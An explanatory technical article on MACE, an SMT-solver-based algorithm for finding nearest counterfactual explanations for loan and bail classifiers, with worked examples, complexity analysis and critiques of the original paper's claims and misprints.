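# MACE: Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations by Karimi, Barthe, Balle and Valera

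## The problem MACE solves: finding the nearest counterfactual

MACE, short for Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations, is an algorithm for explaining the decisions of a classifier, a program that uses data about a person to sort them into one of two classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Given someone the classifier has refused, MACE looks for the smallest change to that person's data that would reverse the decision. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Gilles Barthe, Borja Balle and Isabel Valera introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2020), a paper for the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS). Consequential decisions are ones that matter a good deal to the individual, and the paper's two main cases are loan approval and pretrial bail. *MACE* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) uses the same name for a different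 method, which relies on reinforcement learning.

MACE, published in 2020, uses tools from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Most earlier methods for finding the nearest counterfactual worked only with certain kinds of classifier or distance measure. MACE instead writes the classifier and the distance as logical formulas and passes them to a general-purpose solver.

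### Why, and what would have to change

A person refused a loan might ask why the model rejected the application, or what would have to be different for the model to approve it. Karimi and colleagues distinguish these questions, and MACE addresses only the second.

A small invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a bank looks at two features, income and savings, both in thousands. Income runs from 0 to 100 and savings from 0 to 50. The bank's classifier approves an applicant if

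income + 3 × savings ≥ 140.

An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 20 scores 50 + 60 = 110, so the bank refuses. One common way to explain the refusal is to look for feature values that guarantee it whatever the other values are. Neither value does that alone here, because the applicant would pass with the same savings and an income of 80, or with the same income and savings of 30. The explanation is therefore the whole pair of values, which the applicant already knew. Asking what would have to change gives a more usable answer. Either another 10 thousand in savings or another 30 thousand in income would be enough.

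The applicant learns one way to get approved from "save 10 thousand more", but very little about the rest of the bank's decision boundary. The same answer would be true of a bank that ignores income and approves anyone with savings of 30 thousand or above.

Later work often calls this practical aim algorithmic recourse. A survey by Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) collects several definitions of the term, including a person's ability to get the outcome they want from a fixed model. The word "fixed" matters because the applicant might take two years to save the money, and the advice may no longer hold if the bank retrains its classifier in the meantime.

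Part of the motive for MACE was legal. Karimi and colleagues write that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) grants individuals a right to explanation, but one of the works they cite for this is *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). In it, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argue that people have only a limited "right to be informed" about how a system works, and no right to an explanation of a specific decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since taken a view closer to the MACE paper's reading. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer whom a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the judges found "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy this right, but a national court could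 accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling does not require the nearest counterfactual, and it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Karimi and colleagues also meant semi-automated ones.

### Counterfactuals and the nearest one

Write f for the classifier and X for the set of all inputs it can receive, so that f assigns each x in X an output of 0 or 1. The factual instance, written x̂, is the list of feature values of the person whose decision needs explaining. In the loan example x̂ = (50, 20) and f(x̂) = 0, a refusal. A counterfactual is any input to which the classifier gives the opposite output, and the set of them all is

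CF(x̂) = { x in X : f(x) ≠ f(x̂) }.

For the loan applicant this set contains every combination of income and savings that scores 140 or more. It includes (50, 30) and (80, 20), and also (100, 50), the richest customer the bank can describe. Telling the applicant to become that customer would be correct and useless. Hence the interest in the nearest counterfactual, which Karimi and colleagues define, for a given distance d, as

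x̂* ∈ argmin d(x, x̂), taken over all x in CF(x̂).

"Argmin" means the set of inputs at which the distance is smallest. It is a set because several counterfactuals can tie, and the symbol ∈ means that any one of them will do. The set can also be empty. If the bank required a score strictly above 140, and income and savings could take any real value, there would be no closest counterfactual, because another would always be slightly closer. This matters little in practice, since a counterfactual very close to the limit serves the applicant just as well.

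MACE can also restrict the search to counterfactuals that meet extra conditions, such as not requiring anyone to become younger. It then looks for the nearest counterfactual that meets those conditions.

Finding the nearest counterfactual is similar to finding an adversarial example, which is an input, typically an image, that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Both involve looking for a small change that flips an output. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge the similarity but say the purposes differ. The maker of an adversarial image wants a change that people will not notice, while a refused applicant needs one that they can see and act on.

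### Measuring distance

The definition is only as good as d, and d has to compare unlike things. Income is a number, education level is a ranking, and marital status is neither. Karimi and colleagues first measure the change in each feature separately, on a scale from 0 to 1. For feature j, with old value x̂ⱼ and new value xⱼ, the change δⱼ is:

- |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| / Rⱼ if the feature is numerical, where Rⱼ is the feature's range;
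- |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| / Rⱼ again if the feature is ordinal, meaning that its values are ranked levels;
- 0 if the feature is categorical and stays the same, and 1 if it changes.

In the loan example, raising savings by 10 gives 10/50 = 0.2, and raising income by 30 gives 30/100 = 0.3. An education scale coded 1 to 4 has a range of 3, so moving up one level gives 1/3. Any change to a categorical feature counts as 1. In the bail dataset that Karimi and colleagues use, for instance, the degree of the charge is categorical and the number of prior offences is numerical, so changing the degree of the charge counts as much as going from the fewest priors in the data to the most.

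Dividing by the range removes the units, but the result does not measure effort. In this example, a change of 10 thousand in savings counts as much as a change of 20 thousand in income because the savings range is half as wide. The range can also depend heavily on a few people. If one very wealthy customer stretched the savings range to 200 thousand, the same 10 thousand would add 0.05 to the distance instead of 0.2, even though the applicant would find it no easier to save.

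Karimi and colleagues then combine the separate changes into a single number. With J features, the changes form a list δ = (δ₁, …, δ_J), whose size they measure using three standard norms. The ℓ0 norm counts how many features change, regardless of by how much. The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes, so it penalises the total amount of change. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest single change, so it penalises a large change to any one feature.

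The choice of norm affects the advice. The table below gives three ways for the applicant to reach exactly 140 points. It divides ℓ0 and ℓ1 by the number of features, here two, so that every column runs from 0 to 1.

| Change | New income and savings | ℓ0 ÷ 2 | ℓ1 ÷ 2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings up by 10 | (50, 30) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Income up by 30 | (80, 20) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
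| Income up by 12, savings up by 6 | (62, 26) | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Under ℓ1, the nearest counterfactual is to save 10 thousand more, at a distance of 0.10. Moving savings by one hundredth of their range adds 1.5 points to the score, while moving income by one hundredth of its range adds only 1, so the nearest counterfactual leaves income unchanged. Under ℓ∞, it changes both features. Moving both by a share t of their ranges adds 100t + 150t = 250t points, so gaining the missing 30 points requires t = 0.12, the smallest possible maximum change. The ℓ0 norm assigns the same distance to the first two rows and to less useful advice, such as raising savings all the way to 50, because each changes only one feature.

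An operator who wants few changes, and modest ones, can mix the norms. The general distance in MACE is a weighted sum,

d(x, x̂) = α‖δ‖₀ + β‖δ‖₁ + γ‖δ‖∞,

where α, β and γ are weights of zero or more. To keep d between 0 and 1, which the search relies on, the weights must satisfy

(α + β)J + γ = 1.

The reason is that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can each be as large as J, when every feature changes completely, while ℓ∞ never exceeds 1. The paper misprints this condition as (α + β)/J + γ = 1. With two features and ℓ1 alone, the printed version would set β to 2 and allow distances up to 4. The corrected version sets β to 1/2, which gives the average used in the table. It also agrees with an appendix where the smallest possible ℓ0 step is 1/J.

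In the loan example, an equal blend of averaged ℓ1 and ℓ∞ has weights α = 0, β = 1/4 and γ = 1/2. Under this blend, saving 10 thousand more has a distance of 0.15 and the mixed change to (62, 26) has a distance of 0.12, so the mixed change is nearer, as it is under ℓ∞. All later calculations with this applicant use ℓ1 averaged over the two features, which makes (50, 30) the nearest counterfactual, at a distance of 0.10.

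### Satisfiability and SMT solvers

In the loan example, a few lines of algebra are enough to find the nearest counterfactual. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and neural networks have no such simple boundary. For these models, MACE uses satisfiability, the problem of determining whether any values make a given formula true.

The formulas in question consist of comparisons between arithmetic expressions, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Karimi and colleagues illustrate the idea with

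(x + 2) × (y + 3) ≤ x × y + 16.

Setting x = 2 and y = 1 gives 4 × 4 = 16 on the left and 2 + 16 = 18 on the right, so the inequality holds. One such pair is enough to make the formula satisfiable. Suppose we also require x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3. The original formula simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 10, but the new conditions make 3x + 2y at least 12. The longer formula is therefore unsatisfiable, because no pair of numbers meets all the conditions.

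An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver automates this kind of reasoning. The "theories" are sets of rules, such as those of arithmetic, that let the solver handle numbers as well as true-or-false variables. Given a formula, the solver either returns values that make it true or reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. Z3 and CVC4 are two widely used SMT solvers. Karimi and colleagues treat the solver as a black box that they do not need to modify, but they note that their formulas are linear, meaning that no expression multiplies one variable by another once everything is written out. For linear formulas over the real numbers, some procedures always reach a correct answer, such as the Fourier–Motzkin method, which eliminates the variables one at a time.

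This approach differs from trying out candidates because it can return the verdict "unsatisfiable." That verdict means that no combination of values satisfies the formula, even if there are infinitely many combinations. If a program instead tests a million altered applications and finds no approval, an untested one might still be approved.

The solver's answer may not be the nearest counterfactual, though. Suppose the solver receives a formula that is true of any income and savings that score at least 140 and lie within an averaged ℓ1 distance of 0.20 from the applicant. It could return (50, 30), the nearest counterfactual, but it could also return (60, 30), which satisfies the formula with a score of 150 and a distance of 0.15. Each call to the solver determines whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, so finding the smallest such distance takes a series of calls.

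## Encoding the classifier as a formula and searching for the smallest distance

In each call, MACE gives the SMT solver a formula that is true of an input exactly when that input is a counterfactual within a given distance of the factual instance. The classifier is the hard part to encode, because decision trees and neural networks are not already formulas. MACE treats the classifier as a small computer program and translates it into logic.

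### From program to formula

Karimi and colleagues use a minimal programming language. A program can assign a value to a variable, run one instruction after another, choose between instructions with an if-then-else, repeat an instruction a fixed number of times, and return a result. The bank's classifier from the loan example takes two lines:

s := income + 3 × savings

if s ≥ 140 then return 1 else return 0

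To translate a program, MACE first writes out every loop in full, which it can do because the number of repetitions is fixed in advance. It then renames variables so that no run of the program assigns the same one twice. The instruction x := x + 1 makes sense to a computer, but the equation x = x + 1 is never true, so the new value needs a name of its own, as in x₁ = x₀ + 1. Finally, MACE lists every path that a run can take through the program. Each path becomes a conjunction, meaning a list of conditions joined by "and" (∧). The conditions are an equation for each assignment, the result of each if-test, and the value y that the program returns. The bank's program has two paths:

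- s = income + 3 × savings ∧ s ≥ 140 ∧ y = 1
- s = income + 3 × savings ∧ s < 140 ∧ y = 0

Joining the paths with "or" (∨) gives a disjunction, and this is the characteristic formula, φ_f(x, y). Every run follows exactly one path, so the formula is true of an input x and an output y exactly when f(x) = y. To describe counterfactuals, MACE fixes y at the output that the person did not get:

φ_CF(x) = φ_f(x, 1 − ŷ), where ŷ = f(x̂).

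For the refused applicant, this sets y to 1. That rules out the path that ends in a refusal and leaves the condition income + 3 × savings ≥ 140.

In a decision tree, each path runs from the root to one leaf. Karimi and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, and one numerical feature, x₃. The leftmost leaf becomes

x₁ = 1 ∧ x₃ > 0 ∧ y = 0.

The main text of the paper joins the leaves by conjunction, which must be a slip, and an appendix gives the correct rule, a disjunction. Every other leaf requires the opposite result on at least one of these tests (x₁ = 0 or x₃ ≤ 0), so no input can be in two leaves at once. With a conjunction, the solver would therefore find no counterfactual for anyone.

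A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and then applies a fixed function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. One unit in the paper's example network computes z₁ = x₁ − x₂. If z̃₁ is the value after the ReLU, the formula for this unit is

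z₁ = x₁ − x₂ ∧ [(z̃₁ = z₁ ∧ z₁ ≥ 0) ∨ (z̃₁ = 0 ∧ z₁ < 0)].

With x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 3, the first bracket applies and z̃₁ = 2. With the inputs swapped, z₁ is −2, so the second bracket applies and z̃₁ = 0. The output unit has a similar pair of cases, which set y to 1 or 0 depending on the sign of its sum.

The formula for the whole network is the conjunction of the formulas for its units. It is true of the same inputs and outputs as a list of every complete path through the network, but it is far shorter. The network in the MACE experiments has 20 ReLUs, each either active or inactive, so a full list could contain 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. The conjunction needs only 20 two-way choices, plus one for the output.

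Logistic regression looks harder to encode. It computes a probability σ(w·x + b), where w·x is a weighted sum of the features, b is a constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid function. Linear formulas cannot express σ exactly. However, σ always increases and σ(0) = 1/2, so a classifier that approves people at a probability of one half or more approves them exactly when

w·x + b ≥ 0.

Only this inequality has to go into the formula. A cut-off of 0.7, for example, would change the right-hand side to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The bank's rule has the same form, with weights of 1 and 3 and b = −140.

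This shortcut works because σ is the last step. For networks with sigmoids in their hidden layers, the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes an approximation that encloses the sigmoid curve in boxes. For an input between 0 and 1, for example, the formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. A solver could still prove that no counterfactual exists within some distance, because the looser formula allows every output the real network can produce. But if the solver returned a counterfactual, the real network might still output a refusal for that person.

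The distance goes through the same translation. For the loan applicant, a call with distance threshold δ asks the solver to satisfy

income + 3 × savings ≥ 140 ∧ |income − 50|/100 + |savings − 20|/50 ≤ 2δ,

together with any constraints, such as the permitted ranges of income and savings. The 2 appears because the distance is an average over two features. Absolute values cause no difficulty, since |a| ≤ c means the same as a ≤ c ∧ −a ≤ c.

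### What "model-agnostic" means

Once the classifier is a formula, MACE handles a decision tree and a neural network in the same way. Karimi and colleagues call it model-agnostic because it accepts any model that can be written in the small programming language. The model does not have to be differentiable, because the solver does not use slopes. Methods that follow the slope of the model's output fail on a decision tree, whose output is flat except where it jumps.

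Other researchers usually use "model-agnostic" differently. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to black-box methods, which work with any model because they need only its predictions. The review groups solver-based methods separately because they need "complete model internals". MACE belongs in that group, since its characteristic formula contains the weights of a network or the thresholds of a tree. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, including three of the four MACE authors, lists MACE as "white-box", meaning that it needs all the model's parameters.

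A bank can run MACE on its own model, but an applicant or outside auditor who can only submit applications and see the decisions cannot. They could train an imitation of the bank's model and run MACE on that, but any guarantee would then apply only to the imitation. The "model-agnostic" in MACE's name misled Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), who cite it in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests* among methods "requiring only function evaluations".

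The language can also express models that a solver can't handle well. Its grammar permits any function, including the exponential, so a network with sigmoid activations is a valid program. But the exact formula for that network would not be linear, and the solver might fail to reach an answer. The models that Karimi and colleagues tested (decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and ReLU networks) all lead to linear formulas.

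### Algorithm 1: halving the interval

MACE finds the smallest distance by binary search. It keeps a lower bound δmin and an upper bound δmax on the distance to the nearest counterfactual, and the operator chooses an accuracy parameter ε. The paper's Algorithm 1 works as follows:

1. Set δmin = 0 and δmax = 1.
2. If δmax − δmin is at most ε, stop and return the latest counterfactual together with both bounds.
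3. Otherwise, set δ to the midpoint of the two bounds and ask the solver for a counterfactual that meets the constraints and lies within δ.
4. If the solver returns one, store it and lower δmax to δ. If it reports "unsatisfiable", raise δmin to δ.
5. Go back to step 2.

The table below shows the search steps for the loan applicant, with ε = 0.1. The second column gives the highest score the applicant could reach within each distance. The solver does not compute this score, but it explains the solver's answer.

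| Threshold δ | Highest score within δ | Solver's answer | New bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 240 | counterfactual found | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 185 | counterfactual found | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 147.5 | counterfactual found | 0 and 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | 128.75 | unsatisfiable | 0.0625 and 0.125 |

After four calls the bounds are 0.0625 apart and the search stops. The true minimum, 0.10, lies between them. However, the solver could have returned (50, 32) under the threshold of 0.125. That point has a score of 146 and a distance of 0.12, so the applicant would be told to save 12 thousand more when 10 thousand would be enough. With ε = 0.001 the search would take ten calls, and a counterfactual that changed only savings would require at most about 59 more than the necessary 10,000.

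The paper describes the final δmax as the distance of the returned counterfactual, but in the algorithm it is the last threshold that succeeded, and the counterfactual may be closer. Setting δmax to the counterfactual's actual distance would reduce the number of calls. If the first call returned (60, 30), at a distance of 0.15, the search could lower δmax straight to 0.15, test 0.075 and stop after two calls instead of four.

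### Why the answer is within ε of the best

Write d* for the distance of the nearest counterfactual and x̂_ε for the one that MACE returns. No allowed counterfactual ever lies within δmin, because δmin is either 0, where the only input is the factual instance itself, or a threshold that the solver found unsatisfiable. The stored counterfactual always lies within δmax, because the solver found it under that threshold. Therefore

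δmin < d* ≤ d(x̂_ε, x̂) ≤ δmax.

When the search stops, the outer two numbers differ by at most ε, so the distance of the returned counterfactual exceeds d* by at most ε. Each call halves the interval, which has length 2⁻ᵏ after k calls. The search therefore needs log₂(1/ε) calls, rounded up, which is 10 for ε = 10⁻³ and 17 for ε = 10⁻⁵.

Algorithm 1 as printed never tests the starting value δmax = 1, which leaves a small gap in this argument. With ε = 0.1, if someone's nearest counterfactual is farther away than 0.9375, the solver would return "unsatisfiable" four times and the search would end without a counterfactual. One extra call at δ = 1 closes the gap and would also distinguish this person from someone who has no allowed counterfactual.

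Karimi and colleagues call the lower bound a certificate because the solver constructs a proof whenever it returns "unsatisfiable". In the loan example, the proof shows that no change at a distance of 0.0625 or less, such as saving 6 thousand more, would alter the decision. But Algorithm 1 returns δmin and not the proof, so a sceptical regulator would have to trust the solver or run it again.

The proof also concerns the formula, which may differ slightly from the software that makes the decisions. Solvers for linear real arithmetic treat numbers as exact, whereas real classifiers round them. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* cites work showing that a network proved robust in exact arithmetic may not be robust once numbers are rounded. Rounding would matter most for MACE when a score lies almost exactly on the boundary, which is where nearest counterfactuals tend to be. The bank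 can check the returned counterfactual by running it through its own software, but it has no equally simple check for the lower bound.

### Choosing ε

For the ℓ0 norm, which counts the features that change, a fairly large ε gives an exact answer. With J features, the normalised distance can only be 0, 1/J, 2/J, ..., 1. If ε is smaller than 1/J, the final interval is too short to contain two of these values. Both d* and the distance of the returned counterfactual lie in that interval, so they are equal. The Adult dataset, one of three in the MACE experiments, has 12 features. Four calls shrink the interval to 0.0625, which is less than 1/12, so further calls cannot improve the answer.

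Under the ℓ1 norm, distances can vary continuously, and the right ε depends on what a difference of ε amounts to in practice. If one of 12 features is an account balance with a range of $50,000, an error of 10⁻³ in the averaged ℓ1 distance that falls entirely on this feature amounts to 0.001 × 12 × $50,000 = $600. An error of 10⁻⁵ amounts to $6.

Karimi and colleagues warn that a very small ε can also produce an explanation in which a difference of a few dollars changes a loan decision, which could undermine an applicant's trust. They rightly blame the classifier, since a larger ε might hide how close the applicant was to approval but would not change the decision boundary. They suggest that developers could use such results to check the model's robustness before deployment.

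The guarantee is additive, so it is weak for people already close to approval. If the nearest counterfactual is at a distance of 0.0005 and ε is 0.001, the stated bound allows an answer at 0.0015, three times the minimum distance. The halving does somewhat better, since the tenth threshold is 1/1024, or about 0.00098, which keeps the answer below twice the minimum. If the minimum were 0.0001, the answer could be almost ten times as far. In both cases every call succeeds, so δmin stays at 0 and the certificate does not rule out any closer counterfactual.

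The search could fix this by continuing until the gap between the bounds is at most, say, 10% of δmin, which would guarantee a counterfactual at most 10% farther away than the nearest one. People near the boundary would need more solver calls, but only about one more for each halving of their distance.

### What a single call can cost

The number of calls grows slowly, but that does not limit how long each call takes. Karimi and colleagues remark that the Fourier–Motzkin method can decide their linear formulas "efficiently", though the method can produce a very large number of inequalities. It eliminates a variable by pairing every lower bound on it with every upper bound. If 100 inequalities split evenly into lower and upper bounds, removing one variable produces 2,500 new ones, and removing another could produce more than 1.5 million.

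The more serious problem is disjunction. Fourier–Motzkin applies to inequalities joined by "and", and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the simplex method as highly efficient for these. But every ReLU adds an "or". SMT solvers typically treat each inequality as a true-or-false variable and look for a combination that fits the "ands" and "ors". They then check whether any numbers satisfy all the chosen inequalities. If none do, the solver excludes that combination and tries another. In the worst case, a network with n ReLUs splits into 2ⁿ separate problems, as Katz and colleagues point out. For the 20 ReLUs in the MACE network, that is 1,048,576 problems in a single call, or about 17 minutes at a millisecond each.

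The difficulty depends on the type of model. A single decision tree has one simple region per leaf, so a program can find the closest point in each region and pick the nearest of these. A forest is much harder because an input reaches one leaf in every tree, so each region corresponds to a combination of leaves. Ten trees with 50 leaves each have up to 50¹⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁷. Many of these are empty, but Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted more than a million nonempty regions in ordinary random forests with only a handful of trees.

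Complexity theory suggests that a better solver will not remove this obstacle. Each MACE call checks whether some change of at most a given size flips the output, and Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collect results on this problem in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. For single decision trees and simple linear classifiers, algorithms can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proved, and NP-hard for sums of trees. A polynomial-time algorithm for either would give one for every problem in the class NP, which most researchers think is impossible. Most of these results assume yes-or-no features, but Katz and colleagues prove that verifying ReLU networks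 over real-valued inputs is also NP-complete.

A larger ε reduces the number of calls but doesn't make any of them easier. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty in general either. Artelt and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks with binary inputs can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best. Their objective differs slightly from the distance that MACE minimises, because it adds the prediction error to the weighted size of the change.

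This is the worst case, and solvers often avoid it. If a unit's sum stays positive for every input within the threshold, its ReLU has no effect and the "or" disappears. Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues built for ReLUs, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs, where checking all 2³⁰⁰ cases would be infeasible. MACE uses a general-purpose solver instead. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues write that MACE "might never terminate" on a network of 20 neurons. If an operator stops a call before it finishes, the bounds from the completed calls still hold, but the gap between them may be much wider than ε.

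## Plausibility constraints, coverage and what they leave out

The nearest input that a classifier approves may describe a person who could not exist or whom the applicant could never become. MACE excludes such answers by adding what Karimi and colleagues call plausibility constraints to the formula it gives the solver. Some keep every feature value valid. Others forbid changes nobody can make, such as growing younger, and later papers usually call this second kind actionability constraints.

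### The constraints as formulas

Validity is a concern because models such as logistic regression accept only numbers, and some numeric codes don't correspond to any possible feature value. One-hot encoding turns a categorical feature with k categories into k inputs, each 0 or 1, of which exactly one should be 1. If marital status can be single, married or divorced, a married person is coded as (0, 1, 0). The classifier's formula would also accept (0, 1, 1), which would mean married and divorced at once. Ordinal features use a "thermometer" code, which switches on one more input at each level. The second of four education levels is (1, 1, 0, 0), and a code like (1, 0, 1, 0) has no meaning.

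Each requirement takes one short formula. Mohammadi and colleagues spell out the two for codes, in which f₁, …, f_k are the 0-or-1 inputs for a single feature:

- categorical feature: f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k = 1;
- ordinal feature: f₁ ≥ f₂ ≥ … ≥ f_k;
- numerical feature: xⱼ lies between the lowest and highest values in the training data;
- feature that cannot change: xⱼ = x̂ⱼ;
- feature that can only rise, such as age: xⱼ ≥ x̂ⱼ.

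MACE joins plausibility constraints to the rest of the formula with "and". These constraints can only remove counterfactuals, so the nearest one that remains is never closer than before. Suppose the loan applicant, with an income of 50 and savings of 20, cannot save any more. The constraint savings = 20 removes the previous nearest counterfactual, (50, 30). The nearest is now (80, 20), at a distance of 0.15 instead of 0.10.

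### When 100% coverage holds

Karimi and colleagues report that MACE has 100% coverage by design, "even under plausibility and diversity constraints", but that cannot be true of every constraint. Suppose a second applicant also has an income of 50, but has savings fixed at 10. Even the top income of 100 would give a score of only 100 + 30 = 130, so there is no allowed counterfactual for any algorithm to return.

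When the only constraints are on data type and range, there is rarely any doubt that a counterfactual exists. Everyone in the training data has valid values, so a single person in that data whom the model approves is a counterfactual for everyone it refuses. Karimi and colleagues measured coverage in this setting. If some features must stay fixed, a counterfactual is no longer guaranteed, because the approved person may differ from the applicant in those features.

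Coverage also depends on the solver finishing. When Mohammadi and colleagues ran MACE on networks with 20 ReLUs, it timed out for some of the 500 people in their tests. The 100% figure therefore holds only for people who have an allowed counterfactual and for whom the solver reaches an answer.

A proof that no allowed counterfactual exists is still useful, because it shows the bank that the second applicant has no route to approval under its model.

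### The age experiment

Karimi and colleagues noticed that many of MACE's counterfactuals changed features that the law often protects, including age, race and gender. To study this, they trained a random forest on the Adult dataset and took 500 people to whom it gave the unfavourable prediction. For everyone whose nearest counterfactual changed their age, they ran MACE again with age fixed. In a separate test, they let age rise but not fall. The increases in the table are averages over the people whose original counterfactual broke the new rule.

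| | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed age | 13.2% | 20.4% | 84.4% |
| Increase in distance with age fixed | 9.0% | 100.3% | 32.8% |
| Answers that lowered age | 3.6% | 7.4% | 34.2% |
| Increase in distance if age cannot fall | 0% | 61.3% | 13.9% |

Karimi and colleagues infer that the forest's predictions are "strongly correlated" with age, and that this may be unfair. The ℓ0 results do show that the forest uses age. Of the 66 people whose counterfactual changed age, 27 received an equally near one when age was held fixed, and this new counterfactual changed only one feature. Their original counterfactual must therefore also have changed only one feature, age, so a different age alone would have reversed the prediction for these 27 people.

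But the same 27 people could also have reversed the prediction by changing only their occupation (8 people) or only their capital gains (19) instead of their age. The small average increase of 9.0% suggests that such alternatives were common. An increase of that size would result if about 6 people had to change two features instead of one and the other 60 had no increase.

The figures for the other norms are harder to interpret. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so the solver can also alter age by a smaller amount without increasing the distance, whether or not this helps change the prediction, which inflates the 84.4%. Under ℓ1, a few people near the decision boundary could account for much of the 100.3%, since someone whose distance goes from 0.001 to 0.01 contributes an increase of 900%.

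The word "strongly" is also hard to justify without a comparison, and Karimi and colleagues did not repeat the test with other features. If the nearest counterfactual changes a feature, fixing that feature will tend to increase the distance. In the loan example, fixing savings increases it by 50%, and few people would call a bank unfair for looking at savings. Whether the use of age is unfair depends on the decision and the law. The experiment gives an auditor a good reason to look further, but a smaller increase would not have shown that the model is fair, because features such as marital status can carry information about age.

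### Several suggestions for one person

One nearest counterfactual may not suit the person who receives it. To get alternatives, MACE runs its search again with a diversity clause,

φ_v = ⋀ᵢ ⋁ⱼ (xⱼ ≠ x̂ⁱⱼ),

where x̂ⁱ is the i-th earlier suggestion. The clause requires the new suggestion to differ from each earlier one in at least one feature.

Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with a borrower they call John, a married man aged 40 to 59 from the Credit dataset. A logistic regression model predicts that he will default next month. Using the ℓ1 distance and constraints on his age, sex and marital status, MACE produces several ways to change the prediction, and the paper prints three of them.

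| | Latest bill | Latest payment | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| John now | $370 | $40 | some |
| Suggestion 1 | $368 | $1,448 | some |
| Suggestion 2 | $0 | $1,241 | some |
| Suggestion 3 | $0 | $390 | graduate |

The paper describes the last suggestion as providing documents that confirm a graduate degree. But John has only "some" university education, so he would first have to earn the degree, and the predicted default is a month away. He would also have to reduce his bill to zero and pay $390.

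The three printed suggestions may also be inconsistent with the rest of his record. The model uses his largest payment over the past six months, which was $60, and the suggestions show no change to it. If it stays at $60, his latest payment would exceed his largest in all three. Constraints on single features cannot catch this because each value is valid by itself, but adding the inequality latest payment ≤ largest payment would. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021) includes linear relations and logical implications between features among its constraints, and MACE could express the same conditions.

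The diversity clause is also very weak for numerical features. After telling the loan applicant to reach (50, 30), MACE could suggest (50, 30.01), which means saving another $10. Mohammadi and colleagues instead require a minimum distance between any two suggestions. They set it to 0.01 in their test, which would not help this applicant much because the nearest second suggestion would be (51.2, 29.6), almost the same advice. A minimum of 0.1 would give (62, 26), which splits the effort between income and savings. Its distance from the applicant is 0.12 instead of 0.10, so more variety means larger changes for the applicant.

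### Changing one feature can change another

MACE's distance treats each feature as something a person can adjust separately. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, two of whom also worked on MACE, argue that this makes nearest counterfactuals a poor guide to action. In their example a bank looks at salary X₁ and account balance X₂, and approves a loan if

X₁ + 5 × X₂ ≥ 225,000.

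People in this example save 30% of their salary, so X₂ = 0.3 × X₁ + U₂, where U₂ stands for everything else that affects the balance. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores 200,000, which is 25,000 below the threshold. A method that ignores the link between salary and balance offers two simple options: a balance $5,000 higher or a salary $25,000 higher.

In fact, each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to the balance, which has a weight of five in the score, so the score rises by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, because it brings the applicant to a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000, for a score of exactly 225,000. Someone who followed the advice to earn $25,000 more would score 262,500, far above what the bank requires.

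The paper proposes recourse through minimal interventions (MINT), which searches for the action that takes the least effort, not for the nearest counterfactual. An intervention sets the value of one or more features, and other features may change as a result. Only the features that the person acts on count toward the effort. Here MINT recommends the $10,000 raise, even though it moves the applicant farther from the starting point than the $5,000 in savings would.

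According to the paper, the distance for saving another $5,000 is about twice that for getting a $10,000 raise, which looks too high. Each distance is the change divided by the feature's range, so the ratio is 2 only if salaries have four times the range of balances. In the simulated data, balances are 30% of salary plus modest random variation, so the salary range should be a little over three times the balance range, and the ratio of distances about 1.6. The raise is still the smaller change by this measure, but many people would find it easier to save the $5,000.

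Advice that ignores how features affect each other can also fail outright. In another of the paper's examples, a farming team follows a counterfactual explanation and moves a rice paddy uphill. The air is about 1°C cooler for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield may not improve. In general, making only the listed changes produces the counterfactual if those features do not influence any others.

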